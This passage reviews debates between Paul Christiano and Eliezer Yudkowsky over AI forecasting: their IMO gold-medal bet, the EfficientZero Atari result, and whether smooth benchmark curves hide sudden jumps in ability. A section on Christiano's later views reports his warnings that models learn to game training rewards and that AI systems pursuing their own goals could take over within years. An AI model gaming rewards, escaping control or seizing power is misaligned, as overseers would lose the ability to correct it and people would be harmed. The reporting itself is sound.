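Christiano also said that under the looser deadline in Yudkowsky's original wording, which would have let companies attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, he would have raised his probability from 8% to about 10%. Yudkowsky would then have earned about 0.7 bits for his win instead of one. Christiano thought it would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on a late attempt, but that it would mean they had been predicting different events.

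### The hardest problem and the perfect score

Christiano did better on his side forecasts. He had given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. His rule normally took this to be problem 6, and it did so in 2025 because problem 6 was combinatorics. Neither winning model solved it. OpenAI's model submitted no solution, and Wei wrote that it "knew" it did not have a correct one. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) infers from the marks that no language model even found the right answer.

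The 2024 contest had come closer to proving this forecast wrong. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's exception problem 3 counted as the hardest. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3. Without the exception, his forecast would have held only because AlphaProof exceeded the time limit.

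Christiano had also given an AI that won gold only a 20% chance of a perfect score, and both models solved five of the six problems. If Yudkowsky had put that chance at 40%, for example, and they had bet on it, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.8 / 0.6), or about 0.4 bits, and recovered much of what he lost on gold.

Mowshowitz considered the outcome "not super clear cut" because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem. This matches Christiano's original intuition, but his 8% probability of gold already allowed for a win without the hardest problem and was still too low. Christiano had also planned for this case in the 2022 post. If an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would change his mind in the direction he had promised, but by somewhat less.

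### What other forecasters had expected

Many people had given lower odds than Yudkowsky. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants, including subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

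| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of an AI gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | 2.3% |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% |
| Metaculus | November 2021 | About 8% (open-source AI only) |
| Experts in the tournament | June–October 2022 | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% |
| Manifold | February 2022 | 40–58% |
| Manifold | Early 2025 | 81–85% |
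| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% |

Christiano's 8% was thus an ordinary forecast for its time. By the same scoring, he gained 1.8 bits over the superforecasters, who had at least seven more months of progress to go on, and Yudkowsky gained 2.8. But Yudkowsky lost at least 1.3 bits to the Manifold traders of February 2022, who were betting play money and whose lower price was 40%. His win is therefore weak evidence that he had an unusual insight into AI.

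The result also surprised many researchers at OpenAI, Brown said. As a doctoral student in 2021, Wei had predicted that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and had thought everyone else too optimistic. In his first week at OpenAI, Brown asked him when a model would win IMO gold, and Wei thought it "really unlikely in 2025", as he recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

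Forecasters had been moving the expected date earlier for years. Mowshowitz reproduces one series of median predictions that put the first AI gold in 2043 as of July 2021, 2029 as of July 2022, 2028 as of July 2023 and 2026 as of July 2024. Most of the change came between July 2021 and July 2022, the period in which Christiano and Yudkowsky set their odds.

Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics for Epoch AI, came close to predicting how the 2025 contest would go. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, and almost all of that probability came from the possibility that the contest would include at most one hard combinatorics problem. A commenter quoted this forecast after the contest in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. The contest did include at most one such problem, but general language models received most of the press attention.

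### How much luck was involved

The 2025 problems suited the AI models. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale where 25 is medium and 50 is what he calls "brutal". He rated the five problems that the models solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth at 50. The IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI found only one other contest since 2000 with at least five problems rated 25 or below.

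This probably mattered to the bet. In a usual year, a program that could solve only the easy and medium problems would earn 28 points, which would have missed gold in each of the three previous years. In 2025 there were five such problems. Contestants found them easy too, which pushed the gold threshold up to 35, exactly the score for five perfect solutions. The models might have solved a hard problem in a normal year, since an earlier version of Deep Think had solved one rated 30 and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40, but the 2025 contest doesn't show whether they would have.

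Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals revealed little about new AI capabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved problem 3 when given four tries and came fairly close on two others. The experimental models' main advance was in reliability, because they had to submit a single proof for each problem and got five right without a logical gap. Their proofs also mostly followed the obvious route. On problem 1, they used paragraphs of algebra to prove something a person can see from a picture and explain in a sentence.

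This argument compares July 2025 with the preceding spring, but the bet was about what people could foresee in November 2021. Even if the last step to gold was small, AI had progressed much further in less than four years than Christiano first guessed it would in five.

Before the contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. If so, his forecast was not necessarily badly wrong, since a forecaster should see progress at least that fast about one time in ten, and he had given gold about one chance in twelve. A single bet can't show whether he was unlucky or his forecast was too low.

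He called his earliest estimates a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He had revised them within a week without any new information about AI, so he thought they had little to do with his ability to forecast AI. But he suspected that the same bias, and a wish to be consistent with his earlier statements, had kept his final number too low.

Christiano also blamed how they had chosen the bet. He had made many predictions, and Yudkowsky had picked the one he disagreed with most. An opponent who chooses this way tends to find a forecaster's worst mistakes, so the forecaster can lose even if he is the better predictor on average. This is a reasonable argument for discounting the result, though Christiano had the same chance to pick from Yudkowsky's predictions and found nothing suitable.

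### Why the kind of winner matters

Christiano had expected that if his forecast failed, it would be because a theorem-prover like GPT-f won gold, most likely in a year when four solutions were enough. He thought a program might solve problems 1 and 4, geometry problems, and several mechanical types of algebra and number theory problems, and he estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, ad hoc combinatorics problems.

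AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 fitted this description well, as he noted, and in 2024 they came within a point of gold. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 a theorem-prover from Harmonic solved the same five problems as the winning language models. So his fear was sound, but a second approach also led to gold, which he had not expected. He was still right about hard combinatorics, at least until the end of the bet.

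OpenAI's account gives some support to Christiano's earlier view that a gold medal would be evidence that engineering effort, more than smooth scaling, sets the pace of AI. Brown described a small team, led by Wei, working on a research idea that few people believed in. This sounds like the kind of neglected work in a crowded field where Yudkowsky expects big advances to start.

Other details fit Christiano's picture better. The small team worked inside one of the best-funded companies in the industry and built on a general model that the company was developing anyway. Google DeepMind reached the same score within days by a somewhat different approach, so neither company gained a lead. A year earlier, a weaker DeepMind system had earned 28 points, but it had needed three days and hand-made translations. Christiano expects roughly this order of events when many rich competitors want the same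 thing. He lost on the date, but the way AI reached gold did not especially support the case for sudden takeoff.

### What Christiano has said since

Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to about 40%. By the time of the contest, that looked modest. Mowshowitz observed that many people now gave a 40% chance to much earlier dates, such as 2029.

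In 2023 Christiano wrote that IMO problems are significantly easier than the work scientists do, but not very far from it. He said he would be surprised if developers could not close the gap with 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, or equivalent improvements in algorithms, together with a serious effort to collect the right training data. If an AI had won IMO gold that year, he would have expected transformative AI well before 2030.

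By late 2026, his forecasts were far more alarming than anything he had promised to conclude from the bet. In September, when he announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit board, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

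He put numbers on these risks the following week. He put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). Over three years, he put it near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano – We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026), he put the chance at one in three that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

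In 2022 Christiano gave a 25% chance of transformative AI within 18 years, and he now gives a higher chance of something more powerful within one year. One Olympiad result cannot account for such a large change, so most of it must come from the rest of what he has seen AI do.

These are mainly forecasts about dates, and an early takeoff need not be sudden. In September 2026, Semafor still described Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. But part of what he told Patel is close to Yudkowsky's 2021 position. He explained how developers could train an AI entirely inside a data centre and still end up with one that people had very little chance of controlling. If that happened within a year, it would leave little time for the steady four-year doubling of world output that he had predicted would come first.

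## Whether an Atari-playing program was a sudden jump

A few weeks before the Olympiad bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over a result that was already public. On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games after about two hours of practice at each. He wrote that, if the report was true, it looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI. By the end of the month, Yudkowsky had agreed that the episode counted slightly in Christiano's favour.

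### What EfficientZero did

EfficientZero learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Programs of this kind usually need far more practice than people do. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced EfficientZero, notes that DeepMind's AlphaZero played 21 million games in training, as many as a human professional would play in about 11,500 years.

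*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines a program's *sample efficiency* as 1/S, where S is the number of samples of play the program needs to reach a given score. A program that reaches the same score with half as many samples is twice as sample-efficient.

Ye and colleagues used the Atari 100k test, which allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the program gets 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play, per game. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* that the human players who set the reference scores had about the same practice time. On the test's scale, random play scores 0 and the human player scores 1.

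EfficientZero averaged 1.94 times the human level, and no earlier program had beaten the human average with so little play. That average somewhat overstates its overall performance. The program outscored the human in only 14 of the 26 games, and more than a quarter of the total came from Breakout, where it scored about 14 times the human level.

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero from MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program. MuZero turns the screen into an internal summary, a long list of numbers, and learns to predict how each possible action would change that summary and what reward would follow. Before acting, it uses this model to explore possible sequences of actions, spending most of its computation on the promising ones. MuZero learns its model only from rewards and its own estimates of how well it is doing, which give it very little information per step. This is a major weakness when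 it has only two hours of play to learn from.

EfficientZero also learns by predicting its internal summary of the next screen. It compares the prediction with the summary it computes from the actual screen and adjusts itself to reduce the difference, so each step of play supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from. Without this change, the average score falls from 1.94 to 0.88.

Two smaller changes also helped, and removing either one lowers the average to about 1.5. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps, not the exact step at which each reward will arrive. (In Pong, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to say on which frame.) It also re-evaluates its old games with its current model, because an earlier, weaker version played them.

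### How the jump shrank

Yudkowsky thought the result mattered because he considered this line of research the closest to AGI and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it. A small academic team seemed to have leapt past DeepMind. He noted that MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many as EfficientZero's 100,000. But he immediately added that MuZero seemed to have reached higher scores, and that he couldn't tell how many frames it would have needed just to match EfficientZero.

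That ratio was wrong in two ways. EfficientZero had used 100,000 actions, which is 400,000 frames, so the ratio should have been 500. DeepMind had used 200 million frames to reach much higher scores, so that figure did not measure how much play MuZero needed to reach EfficientZero's level.

The 500-fold reduction in data that Ye and colleagues report is relative to DQN, a DeepMind program from 2015. Over almost seven years, that means sample efficiency doubled about every nine months. Dorner had estimated a doubling time of 11 months for reaching DQN's level, or roughly a 160-fold gain over the same period. On this rough comparison, EfficientZero was about three times as sample-efficient as the trend predicted. Dorner used a larger set of games, so the true figure could be somewhat different.

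Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had joined the chat, pointed out that EfficientZero's scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought a ratio of scores meant little and wanted to know how many frames the previous best program would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit, but nobody had measured the number needed. Yudkowsky emailed the paper's first author, who replied that the necessary runs would take too much time and money.

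The blogger Gwern estimated from a graph in the paper that, for the same amount of play, EfficientZero scored about 3.8 times as high as the more efficient version of MuZero. If MuZero's score kept rising in proportion to its play, it would need about 3.8 times as much play to catch up. This assumption is weak because Atari scores often level off, as Shah had warned, and MuZero would then need much more. Christiano suspected that it would need more than four times as much.

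The previous best program on this test, however, was SPR, not MuZero. Schwarzer and colleagues had built SPR in 2020. It already learned by predicting its own future summaries, but it did not search a tree of possible moves. Gwern's method gives EfficientZero a gain of only about 2.8 over SPR.

| Program | Year | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
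| MuZero, as Ye and colleagues ran it | 2021 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 |

Christiano accepted for the sake of argument that the latest gain was fourfold. He guessed that MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the best program of the year before, and that program perhaps four times as efficient as its own predecessor. The yearly gains would then be 4x, 2x and 4x, so the latest would not be extraordinary. If other programs had been better than MuZero, as SPR was, the middle gain would be larger and the last one smaller.

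These were guesses, and together they imply a 32-fold gain in three years, faster than any of Dorner's estimates for Atari. But researchers had been working on this test for only about two years, and early progress on a new problem is often fast. Dorner found that two programs behind much of the 2019 progress in learning from little play were essentially a 2017 program with different settings, so those gains came more from new attention to the problem than from new ideas.

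Gains of this size have also occurred since. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced a program called BBF that reached human level with a fifth of the samples used by the best earlier program of its type. BBF performed about as well as EfficientZero without tree search and with at most a quarter of the computing time.

Overall progress was slower. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) gives BBF a mean score of 2.25 and a median of 0.92. BBF came a year and a half after EfficientZero, and its mean was somewhat higher but its median was lower. Christiano's 4x-2x-4x pace would have produced a larger improvement. In hindsight, EfficientZero therefore looks a little more like a jump than his sequence suggested, though a far smaller one than Yudkowsky first thought he saw.

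### Crowded fields and neglected corners

Yudkowsky had asked whether a large jump was something that Christiano's view had to "defy or excuse". Christiano thought it was neither, and explained his view as two rules about what typically happens:

1. If many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, a giant jump is surprising, and most progress will not come from such jumps.
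2. If a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it.

If both rules hold for AI that could transform the world, it should arrive through a series of modest steps. Christiano thought jumps were possible but became steadily less likely as more people worked on a problem and aimed more directly at the measure in question.

Few people were trying to build programs that learn Atari games in two hours, and nobody stood to make much money from it. The academics who held the record had the better method of prediction but no tree search, which is hard to build. Christiano thought that combining the two published methods would have beaten the record by a good margin. He would have been more surprised by the result if DeepMind had recently tried as hard as Ye and colleagues and failed. In that case he might have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance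 of making big progress.

It therefore mattered whether DeepMind had tried. Beth Barnes, another researcher in the chat, was puzzled that it had not used such an obvious idea, which people had been discussing since about 2018. Richard Ngo argued that if DeepMind believed sample efficiency was on the path to AGI and still neglected it, then people aiming for AGI do not reliably crowd into the problems that matter. Christiano answered that learning a single Atari game absurdly fast was not an interesting problem even within this area. He thought it quite plausible that DeepMind agreed, though Shah doubted that everyone there did.

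Barnes then asked a friend at DeepMind, who said that the company had tried the idea before it focused on data efficiency, found that it didn't help, and ignored it for a while. DeepMind had since gone back to it. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021), which came out the same week as the EfficientZero paper, added similar kinds of prediction to MuZero. On Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games whose levels keep changing, one version matched ordinary MuZero with a third of the data. Anand had also been a lead author of the SPR paper and was visiting DeepMind from Mila, so the idea had reached DeepMind through one of the academics who developed it.

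Yudkowsky countered mainly with his September argument about neglected areas of large fields. If dangerous AI came from an area with as little work as this one, Christiano's rules would allow a huge jump when it would do the most harm. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from mainstream, profitable research, and Christiano said that something like this was essential to it. Christiano expected anything close to transformative AI to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021, and at least a thousand times as much as EfficientZero had.

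He also said that a big application of AI would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. For example, he would have been truly surprised if EfficientZero had turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

Yudkowsky argued that if EfficientZero did not count because there was no money in Atari, then smooth progress on most other benchmarks should not count for Christiano either, since few of them were profitable. This seems right as far as the second rule goes. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually, and again offered to make predictions in advance.

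A commenter on the published log objected that the first rule depends on how broadly a field is defined. Hardly anyone was building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers succeeded, but plenty of people were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, a gradualist could define the field narrowly enough to call it uncrowded. Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, so in an important field people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology suddenly took the lead on a task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. Defining a field by its task rather than its method makes the rule easier to test, but someone still has to choose the task beforehand.

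### What size of jump would count

On 5 November Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, asked why the argument had not stopped once Gwern's estimate appeared. He had assumed Yudkowsky was talking about a gain of at least tenfold and probably much more. He asked whether Yudkowsky had meant all along that a fourfold gain would falsify Christiano's view.

Yudkowsky had not. He had first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold, and he said he should have made it clearer that Gwern's figure weakened his point. A fourfold gain over two years, he agreed, was "standard software improvement speed" and did not challenge Christiano at all. (He was counting from MuZero, which was two years old. Christiano had put the same fourfold gain into a single year.)

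Karnofsky also asked what kind of jump Yudkowsky expected before a takeoff. Yudkowsky said that a tenfold gain could be enough but that the number was not the key idea. He thought it more likely that some innovation would turn a necessary step from impossible into merely expensive. In a story he was drafting, Google researchers publish a technique that looks like a 20% improvement but happens to let another project's AI keep learning as it operates, which had not worked before.

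This answer makes benchmarks much less useful for settling the dispute. If the decisive innovation can look like a 20% improvement when it is published, a fourfold gain on Atari is weak evidence for either side, and even a real hundredfold gain might not lead to further progress. Yudkowsky's original message had treated the size of the gain as what mattered.

### The conceded point

Christiano returned to the subject on 26 November and said the episode had borne out three of his expectations. The gain was much closer to past progress than Yudkowsky had at first believed, and DeepMind had similar results and had apparently not cared much about the measure. Christiano said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of these had been true, so he deserved some credit when things turned out to be boring.

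Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote, "you win a Bayes point", meaning a little credit as a forecaster. He partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news without allowing for the way authors present their results, but he accepted that this did not explain everything. Such a jump could happen according to his model of AI but shouldn't according to Christiano's, and it mostly hadn't happened.

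The second of Christiano's three expectations is the least convincing. On 4 November, when he first mentioned DeepMind's paper, he wrote that he was unsure whether a similar unpublished result was more likely on his view than on Yudkowsky's, but three weeks later he counted it in his own favour. As he had pointed out, outsiders had also been ahead of DeepMind on this test since SPR. The other two are better supported, because he had questioned both the size of the gain and DeepMind's interest in the test before the evidence came in.

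Both men thought the result should change their views only a little. Yudkowsky noted that nobody yet knew how much longer the older program would have needed, and Christiano agreed that the size of the gain was not settled. Yudkowsky also argued that even jerky progress has to look slow nearly all the time, so Christiano would gain a little credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. Christiano agreed that a single uneventful result had to be judged together with others, and added that people should feel free to point out possibly relevant results without staking much on them.

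A forecaster who expects ordinary outcomes is judged fairly only if he gets credit when they occur. In the first exchange, Christiano had complained that Yudkowsky could not gain much by citing isolated events that Christiano gave a 10% chance, unless Yudkowsky had given them a higher chance and accepted a loss the other 90% of the time. EfficientZero came up only because it looked like a jump, and nobody had started a discussion in the weeks when researchers improved a benchmark by the usual amount.

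## Whether smooth benchmark scores meant smooth gains in ability

One Atari result could not settle much, but Christiano thought a broad set of benchmarks might. In the comments under the September log, he offered to forecast results on any machine-learning benchmark one, two or five years ahead, and suggested theorem-proving, standard language tests, mathematical reasoning and coding. He also passed on Karnofsky's idea of picking ten quantities and counting how many have a year with four times as much change as any earlier year. Someone who expects sudden jumps should expect a higher count.

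Yudkowsky did not take up the offer. He was ready to believe that many of these curves would be smooth, but doubted they had much to do with the abilities he feared.

Christiano had heard a similar answer in September. In a chat the two published, he asked Yudkowsky whether graphs of a model's prediction error against its size would look distinctive as AI reached what Yudkowsky called the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked whether such graphs had jumped when researchers introduced transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3. Christiano thought they hadn't, though he had only one good graph in mind. Yudkowsky said that world-ending AI might also begin without a big jump on existing tasks, and improve much faster on tasks that were not yet popular. If so, scores on popular benchmarks could keep improving smoothly until very late without contradicting his view.

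### What perplexity measures

The argument in the comments was mostly about perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, while a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

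On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, reported perplexity fell from 8.6 for GPT-2 to 3.0 for GPT-3. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, or convert it to bits per character. Loss falls very regularly as developers add parameters, data and computing power, so it is easy to extrapolate.

### The argument over GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, according to Gwern's essay on the *scaling hypothesis*. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, but given a few examples in its prompt, it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from an American college entrance exam.

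Matthew Barnett posted a chart of progress on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but he estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same perplexity one or two years later. He didn't find that very impressive, and suggested that GPT-3 had attracted so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing. (He later took back the word "marketing".)

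Gwern replied that OpenAI had barely announced the model, and that Barnett's chart was "a precise answer to the wrong question". No one can tell from the scores alone that a model will be useful at 0.80 bits per character but largely useless at 0.90. Gwern imagined asking a forecaster who has only the perplexity curve at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when it would solve Winograd schemas, and how much economic value the next 0.01 bits would add. The forecaster could answer only by extending the line.

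Gwern also argued that a model learns hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each of which improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Perplexity averages over all of them, so abilities that arrived suddenly but at different times would still produce a smooth curve.

Barnett admitted that he could not point to anyone who had predicted in 2018 what a model of GPT-3's size would do. He had only meant that its measured performance was foreseeable. He also found it a little suspicious that the quantities that changed smoothly were easy to measure and the ones that jumped were not. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, replied that arithmetic is easy to measure and that performance on it had jumped.

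Yudkowsky said that Gwern's unanswered questions were part of why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He wrote that people want to know when humans will land on the Moon, and they can't work that out from a smooth trend in brain size over the last million years. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could use the smooth curves, because they would know where on each curve the important abilities appear.

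Christiano thought this misdescribed him. He replied that people who extrapolate usually work from scores on the tasks they care about, and that he was happy to forecast those scores, the jobs AI does, or the money people pay for it. He said Yudkowsky could propose something else if he thought none of these measured the right thing. Yudkowsky answered that the important milestones are often hard to define even afterwards. For example, GPT-3 had become useful without retraining, but he did not see how anyone could have turned that into a bet beforehand.

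Christiano's answer addresses the complaint about perplexity, because forecasting a task score directly does not require knowing what perplexity means. It is less helpful for abilities that nobody has yet built a test for, which were the ones Yudkowsky cared about most.

A commenter called Vaniver gave Elo ratings in Go and chess as an example of a useful smooth measure, because they convert directly into winning chances. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%, an equal player 50%, and a player 400 points above about 91%. So a forecaster who extends the trend in Go programs' ratings to the level of human professionals can predict when programs will start to win, even if the wins arrive suddenly. Nobody had a similar conversion from perplexity to revenue or to the ability to break into computers.

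Harris added that developers increase model size in large steps. Even if an ability improves smoothly with size, a new model can already be halfway up the curve, as GPT-3 was in arithmetic, and nobody sees the stages in between.

GPT-3 provided some support for both sides. Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei, who worked on it at OpenAI, with predicting that larger networks would keep improving when many people expected them to level off. Christiano thought this was the interesting claim about GPT-3, and it is a claim that a trend would continue. But Amodei predicted general progress and did not list the particular skills that appeared.

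### The BIG-bench preview

Another commenter, RomanS, thought new data from BIG-bench might soon test Christiano's view. BIG-bench was a collection of about 200 varied language tasks that Google had gathered from many contributors. Its organisers had shown preliminary results at a workshop. Between 10 million and 10 billion parameters, the overall score rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of points. Above 10 billion, the score rose much faster, roughly in proportion to size. On some tasks, models went from near-zero to almost human performance.

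A reader suggested that the way people chose the tasks could explain the bend. If scores on most tasks follow an S-curve, they rise fastest around the middle. Contributors had good reason to submit problems that existing models could not solve, and scores on many of those would reach the steep part of the curve at about the same model size. OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 showed no such acceleration except in arithmetic. RomanS agreed that the choice of tasks might explain the bend. The organisers had accepted nearly every task, contributors had favoured the hardest ones they could imagine, and the preview covered only about 90 of the 206.

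Another reply in the thread, closer to Christiano's view of the economy, was that useful work takes many skills. When AI suddenly masters one, another becomes the bottleneck, so output rises more smoothly than any single score. The smoothing fails only if most of the necessary skills jump together.

### Whether the choice of metric creates the jumps

One commenter had predicted at least two cases in 2022, and at least 100 by 2030, in which making a model 100 times larger would produce a disproportionate gain in ability. In June 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) gave such cases a name. It called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Typically, models score no better than chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. The paper's account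 was close to Gwern's position.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce the apparent jumps, while continuous ones show predictable improvement. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of credit is p¹⁰.

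| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column can rise steadily for years while the right column stays near zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark measures only how often a hidden continuous score passes a threshold. It recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a continuous score, with different prompts and when results are broken down by difficulty before calling the ability emergent.

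Schaeffer and colleagues' argument weakens the claim that nobody could have seen the jump coming. The jump still matters, because a person who needs the sum usually needs all ten digits, and they did not tell people to stop using all-or-nothing scores. For the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, this means that a smooth curve and a sudden practical change can both be real, and that a forecaster needs to know how one converts into the other.

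Some jumps remain even with a better metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, repeated the test on two sets of multiple-choice exams, using the probability that a model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. (A model that guesses evenly among four options scores 0.75.) On both continuous measures, models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, and then improved. Ability therefore had a threshold, but at a particular place on a smooth curve. Yudkowsky had said that one could learn this kind of fact by watching other planets.

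Scores look smoother across released models as a group. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. But a leaderboard mixes models of many designs, which could blur a sharp threshold within one family.

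### How well researchers can now forecast abilities

Researchers can now answer some of the questions Gwern put to the imaginary forecaster. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted their accuracy on twelve benchmarks directly from the computing power used in training (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). Their formula is −log Q = A / C^α, where Q is accuracy above chance on a scale from 0 to 1, C is computing power, and A and α are constants for each benchmark.

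The formula produces an S-curve. Each time C grows enough to double C^α, the left side halves and Q becomes its square root. Successive doublings therefore raise a score of 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The second and third doublings each add more than 20 percentage points, though the formula stays the same.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems. OpenAI had already reported in 2023 that it forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models that used as little as a thousandth of the computing power, though results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

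This supports Christiano's claim that people can forecast task scores as well as perplexity. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula without any run that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy. Their method therefore predicts how an ability will grow once it has appeared, whereas Gwern mostly wanted to know when it would appear.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found forecasting much less reliable in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, and scores improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, fluctuated heavily or rose suddenly. Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one laboratory's experiments but rose and fell in another's, where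 the questions had fewer answer choices.

The 39% probably understates the share of tasks that can be predicted. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if it closely fitted a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task that followed an S-curve would not count. A formula like Krajewski's could fit some of those tasks, but it would not help with tasks on which larger models do worse.

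Later work explains part of the disagreement. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds closely to ability when the training data stays the same, even if the network's design changes. It also finds that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular results but do not eliminate them. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that averages over many tasks are more predictable than most single scores, as one would expect from Gwern's account of perplexity.

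Progress can also be measured before an ability shows up in test scores. On tests where small models score near chance, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures the probability a model gives to the correct answer. This probability rises long before the model starts getting answers right, and models trained in different ways all fall on one curve when it is plotted against loss. A forecaster can therefore see that an ability is approaching, but still has to work out when the model will answer reliably.

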